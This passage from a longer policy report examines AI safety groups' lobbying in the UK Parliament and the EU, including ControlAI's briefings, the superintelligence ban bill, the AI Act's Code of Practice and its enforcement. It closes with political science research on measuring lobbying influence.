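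Even when a donor is named, it may be unclear whose interests the money represents. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that the Brockmans give in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms. Perplexity, an AI search company that is barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a legally separate entity. Public First often accuses Leading the Future of hiding its aims, but the accusation would be more credible if Public First Action named its own donors.

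## What have safety groups achieved in the British Parliament?

By early December 2026, Britain had no law on frontier AI and no timetable for one, although the governing Labour Party had promised binding rules in 2024. ControlAI, the most active safety group in Westminster, had persuaded 125 legislators to sign a statement calling for such rules, and one of them had introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence. Ministers paid much more attention to the subject that autumn, but probably more because of a cyberattack and a warning from the government's own experts than because of the signatures.

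### The groups and the government's timetable

ControlAI, a London nonprofit with fewer than 15 staff, campaigns publicly and lobbies legislators individually. Its backers include Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. PauseAI UK organizes protests and, like PauseAI US, wants an international pause in training. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, mostly advises officials on extreme risks. In 2024 it urged the government to set up a reporting system for AI incidents. Think tanks' work is harder for outsiders to track than protests or petitions, because they can seldom tell which paper an official used.

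A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of the House's schedule. A group that wants a law therefore has to persuade ministers eventually, and it works with other legislators mostly to put pressure on those ministers.

Debates are the easiest thing for safety groups to get. Independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened one on AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister must reply but MPs can't vote, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). The House of Lords, the unelected upper house, debated AI risks including extinction on January 8, 2026, and superintelligence on January 29. In the second debate, one peer recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos and helped set a standard for other countries, according to Parallel Parliament's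 *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). The peer hoped Britain could do the same for superintelligence before anyone builds it.

Select committees can question ministers and publish recommendations, which the government answers but doesn't have to accept. Legislators can also propose amendments to a government bill. This is attractive because the bill will probably pass, but the government's majority can vote the amendment down.

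A private member's bill, which a legislator introduces without the government, is the weakest route to a new law because one shout of "Object" can postpone it. On July 11, 2025, MPs postponed a series of bills this way until September, including one on hospice funding (Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025)). An AI regulation bill that began in the Lords in March 2025 has also made little progress. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only its first reading, a formality without debate.

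### How ControlAI briefs legislators

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 legislators between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. About a third were MPs, a third were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She describes her method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She first looked for legislators with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she started cold-emailing others. She offered a 45-minute meeting and kept writing until they answered. Most of the legislators knew AI only from occasionally using chatbots. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so few offices could research the subject themselves.

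García Martínez learned not to open with her own claim that AI might cause human extinction, because a stranger from a small nonprofit has little authority. Instead, she showed legislators a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, signed by prominent scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some legislators suspected the executives of hyping their products. She answered that scientists with no such interest had signed too, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

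Other objections were harder to anticipate. One legislator was sure a company's board would stop a dangerous project because "That is what boards are for!" A staffer told her ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. In her follow-up, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, she recalls another legislator interrupting to ask what they could do about the threat. She now suggests next steps much earlier in the meeting.

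Parliamentary staff had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, about one in three of the legislators García Martínez met had signed. A year later the rate was about 48.5 percent, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. The 125 supporters at that point were 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 from the other legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with only about three staff working on lobbying in Britain.

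These figures come mostly from ControlAI. The analysis is by members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The success rate leaves out everyone who ignored the emails, and people who accept a meeting are probably easier to persuade. The Torchbearer members also claim ControlAI has signed up about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, but they seem to have divided all 125 supporters by the membership of Westminster alone. Counting only the supporters who sit in Westminster gives about 6.6 percent. In the Commons, which matters most for passing a law, ControlAI had the support of roughly 46 of 650 MPs.

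Recruiting that many supporters with three people is still impressive. Volunteers helped less than one might expect. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to legislators, but these brought in only an estimated five to ten supporters.

### What the 125 supporters signed

In its three-paragraph statement, ControlAI says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads consider the risk of extinction a global priority. It contrasts useful specialized AI with superintelligence, which it describes as a danger to national and global security. It calls on Britain to benefit from AI safely by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

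In its 2024 manifesto, Labour pledged binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Hansen in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*. A Labour MP who signed was asking the government to do what the party had already promised voters. The Torchbearer paper rates this as a "high" demand on legislators. That seems right about the talk of extinction, which could have embarrassed a signer, but wrong about the call for binding regulation.

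The statement doesn't mention a ban. ControlAI has since started asking for one, and some supporters have publicly called for it, but the figure of 125 counts support for the earlier, milder request.

### PauseAI's letter about Google DeepMind

PauseAI's best-known British campaign targeted Google. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they test their models for severe risks. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, which it published only weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise.

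Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. No British regulator could settle the dispute, because the Seoul commitments were voluntary. This gave PauseAI a concrete example of why a company's promise might need to be backed by law. PauseAI found 60 signers in far less time than ControlAI had needed for its first 100, but signing a letter that criticizes one company is a smaller step than endorsing regulation.

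### From an off switch to a ban

In March 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Eleven MPs from three parties backed it. In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Sobel used the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* to urge the House of Lords to take up the idea.

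On September 8 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition depends on what the system could do, unlike the American state laws, which depend on how much computing power a developer used.

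Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army, so the draft also restricts the steps that might lead there:

- large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and for what;
- developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons by itself;
- nobody could work on AI that does AI research with little human direction.

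Under the ban, researchers at a London company could go to prison for life if they let an AI system choose its own experiments and use the results to redesign the next model without a person approving each main stage. This would apply even if the new model turned out to be harmless. The company could owe £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Good intentions would be no defense to a charge of deliberately developing superintelligence. The ban could affect work that developers are already doing, well before anyone reaches superintelligence.

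Private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government refused to support this one, saying it wasn't the "right approach", but said it was exploring narrower action on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### The bill that Labour promised

The government had been putting off its own bill for two years. In July 2025 it was still "looking at the case for legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When asked about the bill's timetable in January 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government doesn't speculate about future legislation (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at cabinet meetings, but the government's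 AI update of September 7 listed no frontier AI bill.

A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties that depend on each system's risks. Its request was broader than ControlAI's, covering harms to people's rights as well as catastrophe. In its reply of November 20, the government stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

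Narayan also argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centers and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the AI lawyer John Buyers said that Narayan's copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that copies protected work without a license risks a lawsuit from the owner, which is different from a ban on training. The developer could also pay for licenses or train the model abroad.

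Ministers eventually asked Parliament for new powers. In mid-October the government added a clause to its cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalize those that refused. A developer could come under these rules if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that Parliament would have almost no time to examine the clause. She also warned that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cited research that developers had already delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain compared with the United States.

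| Proposal | Who proposed it | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown amendment | Alex Sobel, with ControlAI | Let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency | Sobel asked the Lords to take it up in July 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Alex Sobel, with ControlAI | Ban superintelligence and restrict work leading to it | Introduced September 8, 2026, without government support |
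| Clause on AI developers | The government | Let ministers inspect companies and require tests | Added to the cybersecurity bill in October 2026 |

### Did the signatures change policy?

The October clause is the measure most likely to have resulted from safety groups' lobbying. It is part of the bill Sobel had tried to amend, and it came a month after the government rejected his ban but said it was looking at narrower measures. But ministers chose inspection and testing rather than the off switch Sobel had asked for. The summer's attacks by AI agents also gave them a reason to act that was unrelated to ControlAI.

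Burnham's own change of mind is even harder to credit to the campaign. ControlAI already had its 125 supporters when he took office, yet AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on it, which he would chair. By then a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the AI Security Institute had written to him about the growing risks. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough attributes the change to the attack and the letter.

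ControlAI's defenders can reply that its briefings prepared legislators to take such warnings seriously. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes awareness as the first step, to be followed by national bans and an international agreement. This defence may be right, but it would be hard to disprove. Even the Torchbearer paper concedes that it remains to be seen whether the support will lead to enacted policy.

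ControlAI is still far from matching the Big Ask, a climate campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. The government announced a climate bill within 18 months of the launch, and 412 MPs eventually signed a motion supporting the campaign. The Big Ask had more than 100 partner organizations, about 200,000 letter writers and a subject most MPs already accepted, so ControlAI's slower progress is unsurprising.

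ControlAI has also concentrated on people who can't set the government's agenda. According to Torchbearer, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers from late 2024 through 2025, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office and give it a draft bill. Ministers have many reasons to meet large companies, and the records omit informal contacts, but the gap is wide enough to matter because ministers decide which bills go forward.

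Burnham now wants an international agreement before any British AI bill. He hopes the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, will adopt a "Manchester Compact" that November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI useful and out of the wrong hands. Openness and independent checks already appear in American state laws. The part on human control could go much further than those laws. ControlAI argues that nobody could control a superintelligent system. If governments accepted that and held to Burnham's principle that humans must "always retain control", they would have to ban such systems.

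## What have safety groups achieved in the European Union?

The European Union (EU) regulates frontier AI more strictly than any American state. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Since August 2, 2026, officials in Brussels have had the power to test those models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The first draft of the act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Safety groups began asking for such rules that year, but they had many allies, and the release of ChatGPT later strengthened the case. The groups' clearest defeat was the failure of a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

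### The groups and their money

Five groups lobby on frontier risk in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns in the United States, publishes a widely read newsletter on the AI Act. The Future Society is a Boston nonprofit with a European policy team. SaferAI, founded by Siméon Campos in France, specializes in risk management, and Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank with a Brussels office. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, works on biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions as well as AI.

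Public records cover these groups unevenly. The figures for The Future Society come from the EU Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists, as republished in LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). The best recent source for the Future of Life Institute is its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The third row draws on the Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and its Dutch accounts, *Standard form publication requirement*.

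| Group | Year | Money | Staff | Declared lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | 2023 | Budget of €1.99 million | Four people on EU policy, equal to two full-time | No figure required |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Donations of about €38.5 million | Three named lobbyists in Germany | €0 in Germany |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | Spending of €7.28 million | 35 full-time equivalents | €939,563, on all its subjects |

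The Future of Life Institute is far richer than the others, and nearly all of its 2025 donations came from one unrestricted gift by the Lightcone Foundation. The German entry doesn't show how much of that money reaches Brussels. In it, the institute reports no spending or staff time on lobbying in Germany but describes direct meetings with members of the Bundestag, so it probably treated the cost as negligible.

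The Centre for Future Generations raised its spending on lobbying and advocacy by 54 percent in 2025. But its total spending exceeded its income by about €1.7 million, and it ended the year with only €465,000 in its continuity reserve. It will need new donors to keep spending at that rate.

The EU register also shows that The Future Society received €365,000 from the Future of Life Institute in 2023, or 18 percent of its budget. This gives some support to the charge that a few donors promote their views through many groups. However, The Future Society received more, €750,000, from DALHAP Investments, and a grant doesn't prove that the donor chose the recipient's positions.

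### Comparing them with the companies

A company's entry in the EU lobbying register gives the amount it spends on lobbying the EU. Since September 2021, a nonprofit has had to report only its total budget, which may include research and work on other continents. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a searchable database of the register, therefore warns that comparing the two figures is misleading. Comparing The Future Society's total budget of €1.99 million with a company's lobbying budget would make the nonprofit look much more powerful than it is.

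The entries are also almost entirely self-reported and may be unchecked, as LobbyFacts notes. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament who wants a compulsory register, points out that the law doesn't require registration and that there are no effective sanctions.

Even so, digital companies spend far more on lobbying than safety groups do. The companies and their associations declared €151 million in lobbying spending in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated the totals from the register. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* puts Meta's share at €10 million. The Future Society had the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists, while *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* puts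 the industry's total at 890, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

Much of that industry money is spent lobbying on subjects other than AI, such as competition law and online platforms. Some of the increase may also reflect better disclosure. A record 4,112 organizations joined the register in 2025, largely because EU institutions made registration a condition for some kinds of contact, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU’s ear?*. A newer ranking puts Big Tech's spending lower, at €73 million a year, because it counts only organizations that declare at least €1 million each (*Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026)).

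### Where a group can intervene

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose an EU law. It consults the public first, so groups can comment before any politician has defended a text. The European Parliament then amends the proposal, and a group that wants to shape the amendments needs a sympathetic member on the right committee, much as in Washington.

National governments amend a proposed law separately in the Council of the EU, and to influence them a group has to lobby in their capitals. Blocking a law takes at least four states that together have more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent, so they need only one more state.

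Negotiators from the three institutions then settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. They can trade away a provision overnight, and outsiders may learn of it only from leaks. Once the law is in force, the technical details go into standards and codes of practice. These documents get little press coverage, which favors organizations with staff who can read and comment on long technical drafts.

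### General-purpose models enter the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so a tool for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model with no particular purpose didn't fit this scheme. In its comments that August, the Future of Life Institute asked the EU to cover general-purpose systems too. Otherwise, a small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would carry the legal duties, though only the model's developer could fix the model's flaws.

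Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, first responded in November 2021 by proposing that general-purpose systems should not automatically fall under the act. France, the next chair, reversed this in May 2022 and proposed duties for their developers. That was six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so public alarm about chatbots can't explain why lawmakers took up the subject, though it helps explain why Parliament's version of June 2023 had a separate article on foundation models.

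By then, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, also wanted rules for these models, as did consumer organizations and many academics who cared more about bias than about catastrophe. An association of small digital companies wanted them too, because its members would otherwise have been responsible for models they hadn't built. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves.

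The hardest fight came in November 2023, weeks before the final trilogue, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France now had a promising developer, Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three governments feared that binding rules would hold these companies back while American rivals extended their lead.

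The Future Society had published a plan that autumn for tiered duties that would rise with a model's capabilities. LobbyFacts records that it discussed the AI Act with Commission cabinets (the commissioners' personal advisers) on October 6, November 23 and November 30. The last two meetings fell in the middle of the dispute. The records show that a tiny group got access at a critical moment, but not what the advisers did afterward. The Commission and Spain, which chaired the Council, were already promoting tiers as a way to satisfy both sides.

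Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on December 8, 2023, and it took effect the following August. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models trained with less compute if it considers them as capable. Developers of models in this category must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

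The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall in the EU's strict tier but outside California's law.

The groups got binding duties and a tier for the most capable models, though three of the EU's largest states had resisted both. They didn't get compulsory outside audits. Parliament's text had mentioned involving independent experts in evaluating foundation models, but the final act lets developers evaluate their models themselves.

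### Writing the Code of Practice

The act's duties for the upper tier take up barely a page, so the EU commissioned a Code of Practice to spell them out. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part in drafting it. The independent experts who chaired the work included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who had been warning of catastrophic risk. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on July 10, 2025.

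Expertise gave people from the safety field access to the drafting of the Code of Practice. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the Commission's AI Office on the code, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*. The Future Society listed the drafting process among its lobbying targets. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said that SaferAI had published its own framework for managing frontier risk and that the code had "largely improved upon" it, but he didn't say the drafters copied his work. Bengio was one of the chairs, so many of these ideas would probably have reached the drafters anyway.

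Companies had better access in some respects. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers got their own workshops with the chairs, while most civil society participants were limited to large online meetings.

The safety chapter became narrower between the first draft and the last. The first listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final text names four that signers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signers must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more say over which ones count. This hurt civil rights groups more than safety groups, whose main concerns stayed on the list.

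The requirement for outside evaluation survived, with two exceptions. A signer must use independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signer can't find anyone qualified. The table compares these and other terms with California's SB 53.

| Subject | EU act and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
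| Outside evaluation | Required by the code, with exceptions | Not required |
| Theft of model weights | Report within five days, even if nobody is hurt | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Public safety plan | Summary, where needed to manage systemic risk | Published plan, with redactions |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

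The EU requires developers to report more to its regulator than California does, but to publish less. Its potential fines are also much larger. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it objected to the rules on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the act and show in some other way that it complies.

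### Liability and the Omnibus

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Future Society listed the directive as one of its targets. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.

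Victims still have some protection under a revised directive on defective products, which treats software as a product and applies to goods sold from December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, and doesn't require victims to prove that the maker was careless. But they must generally show a defect, which may be hard with a model whose workings even its developer doesn't fully understand.

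The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, did only limited damage to the safety groups' cause. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked the EU to pause the rules on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. The final Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed only the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, remained in force, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

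The delay mainly hurts people whom a biased hiring or credit system may reject, and the groups that represent them. In November 2026 The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety center CeSIA sent EU leaders an open letter focused on enforcing the rules for frontier models. None of its four points, as summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, is a request to restore the old dates.

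The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). As in Utah, legislators moved faster on a harm that voters could already see.

### Enforcement since August 2026

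The Commission could not punish breaches of the rules for general-purpose AI models during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). No American state can keep a dangerous frontier model off its market, and the FRONTIER Act would have given the federal government a comparable power only in cases of imminent danger.

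Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect. That may be enough to test a few models thoroughly, but the unit has to keep up with several developers that each release new models many times a year.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers in the upper tier. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

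By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that year's safety incidents. According to Uuk, whose newsletter the Future of Life Institute publishes, the Commission asked how many there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The November letter urges the Commission to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. It also identifies a weakness in the system the groups helped create, which is that the strictest duties depend largely on what developers report about themselves, including how much computing power they used. The signers want the EU to be able to verify those claims, and the same small office would need more experts and equipment to do so.

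The groups now have a contact on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. The panel can formally alert the office when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to act.

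## How can anyone tell whether the lobbying changed the outcome?

When a bill passes, every group that backed it can claim a win. A group may have caused the bill to pass, improved its text, or merely endorsed a bill that would have passed anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, so researchers and donors rely on indirect evidence, and much of the evidence about the safety groups comes from the groups themselves.

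Some outcomes have several causes, any one of which would have been enough. If opposition from governors and state attorneys general was enough to defeat the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, the safety groups' campaign did not change the outcome.

One person can decide a close vote, however. The House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. A phone call to her office in May might have done more than all the letters that followed, although Republican leaders could have found another vote.

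### What political scientists have found

In the largest study of its kind, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for four years. They asked a random sample of lobbyists to name the last federal issue each had worked on, to avoid choosing only famous cases. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and identified 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same result on an issue. They then compared each side's money, members and government allies with what it got.

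Policy had not changed on 68 of the issues after two years, or on 58 after four. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. The side with more of other resources, such as campaign contributions or members, got what it wanted 45 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource.

Lobbying may still matter. A well-funded side tends to attract well-funded opponents, and rich and poor groups often work together, so most sides were fairly evenly matched. If their efforts cancel out, a side that stopped lobbying could lose badly. Resources mattered somewhat more when one side had far more of them. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues on which they had a large advantage, while challengers won five of the twelve on which they did. In the study's statistical model, moving a challenger from the 20th to the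 80th percentile of relative resources raised its chance of some success within two years from 17 to 32 percent. After four years, the model showed no significant effect.

The president's position made a bigger difference. When the administration defended existing policy, the chance of change within two years fell from 24 percent to 6 percent. When it wanted change, the chance that existing policy would survive fell from 88 percent to 29 percent.

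By these standards, it is normal for a federal frontier AI bill to fail in one Congress, especially when the White House opposes binding rules, so the failure is weak evidence that ARI lobbied badly. Stopping preemption should have been easier, because defenders of existing policy usually win. But President Trump backed the attempt to put preemption in the 2025 defense bill, and presidents in the study got significant change on most of the issues where they sought it. The attempt's defeat was therefore a less ordinary result, though that doesn't show who caused it.

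The study gives little support for ARI's heavy spending on former Senate aides. Organizations whose lobbyists had recently left government were slightly more likely to win, but the correlation never exceeded 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The interviews date from 1999 to 2002, and Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisited the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the findings still hold. A Cato Institute review of the original book points out that the sample centers on Congress and organized interests may have more influence over agencies. The safety groups now lobby the state offices that will run the new laws, so the study may be a poor guide to that part of their work. The Sunlight Foundation argued in *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) that total spending cancels out but the positions of a few entrenched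 groups still affect which policies pass. The safety groups are too new to be among those entrenched groups.

Lobbying may also affect which bills come up for a vote more than how legislators vote on them. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which list the organizations for and against each bill. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when it was directed against them. It didn't appear to win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the outcomes, because groups may prefer to back bills that already look likely to advance. The pattern fits Utah, where Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill cleared its committee easily but never got a floor vote.

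Experiments can show whether lobbying caused an outcome. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran briefed randomly chosen legislators in their offices on a random selection of veterans' bills. The legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he explained, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. When a legislative staffer gave the same information, the rate was 26.7 percent, but more than half of the gain over the control group came from chance differences in the bills. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and asked for supportive tweets, with no detectable effect.

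Legislators may trust the same facts less when a lobbyist delivers them. If so, the Center for AI Policy's hundreds of congressional meetings are weak evidence of its influence. Camp and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a call from an interest group's staff made no difference but calls from constituents may have helped. That gives some support to Encode's practice of letting parents speak for themselves. But all four experiments dealt with proposals lawmakers were already considering, and none tested what a group can achieve by drafting a bill or negotiating amendments, which is how Encode claims to have influenced SB 53.

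### Four ways to check a claim

The most direct check is to compare a group's written requests with successive versions of a bill. A match is the strongest evidence of influence when the request was specific, came before the change and came from nobody else. By this test, the evidence that the California Chamber of Commerce and its partners influenced SB 53 is fairly strong, because many of their requests ended up in the bill. Sponsors help write the text in private and seldom leave such a clear record, so this method tends to detect an opponent's influence more easily than a sponsor's.

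A second check is to ask people who have no reason to flatter the group. Senator Ted Cruz's complaint about "outside interests" is one example of such testimony. The bill's author also knows what happened, but may overstate the group's role because they want its help with the next bill. The best witness would be an opposing lobbyist who could say what they were about to win before the group intervened.

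Comparing states with and without a campaign provides weak evidence, because only three states have frontier AI laws and the groups choose places where they expect to do well. The groups could learn more by running comparisons within a campaign. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), from the education advocacy group 50CAN, recommends control groups for specific questions about tactics, though it concedes that they can't settle every debate. ControlAI, for example, could randomly choose half of the legislators to email first, then compare how many in each half publicly support regulation a few months later. Donors would learn more from that comparison than from the share of ControlAI's meetings that end in a signature.

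Finally, opponents' reactions can be evidence of influence when they take money or effort. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores suggests that its donors thought he mattered, and OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode could suggest that OpenAI thought the same of Encode. But opponents can misjudge a threat, or may be reacting to a bill's author instead of the groups behind it. And if OpenAI issued the subpoenas because of Elon Musk's lawsuit, as it says, they aren't evidence of Encode's influence on SB 53.

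### The dispute over SB 53

Revanur's interviewer at 80,000 Hours raised the skeptic's case that SB 53 was much weaker than the vetoed SB 1047, and that by 2025 reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem before answering, had made people more alarmed about AI. Revanur called these criticisms fair and said the law "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". She also conceded that Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended what became the law's "core bones".

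She replied that the campaign for SB 1047 had built a coalition, a working relationship with Scott Wiener's office and enough pressure that Newsom convened the experts. She also argued that advocates had preserved the bill's rules on models that companies use internally during the negotiations on SB 53.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The political climate had shifted | Reasoning models had worried people in Sacramento, by Revanur's account | Newsom or his staff giving this as a reason for signing |
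| The experts supplied the content | Wiener announced the main additions three weeks after their report | Drafts showing what he had planned before they reported |
| SB 1047 prepared the ground | Newsom convened the experts after vetoing it | His staff saying he wouldn't have done so otherwise |
| Advocates saved the internal-use rules | The rules survived in weaker form, although trade associations opposed the quarterly summaries | Dated drafts or an industry negotiator showing that Wiener was ready to drop them |

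Greater anxiety about AI among legislators explains little about the outcome unless the governor shared it. The legislature had passed the stricter SB 1047 by wide margins in August 2024, before o3 came out, so the governor was the one who had to change his mind.

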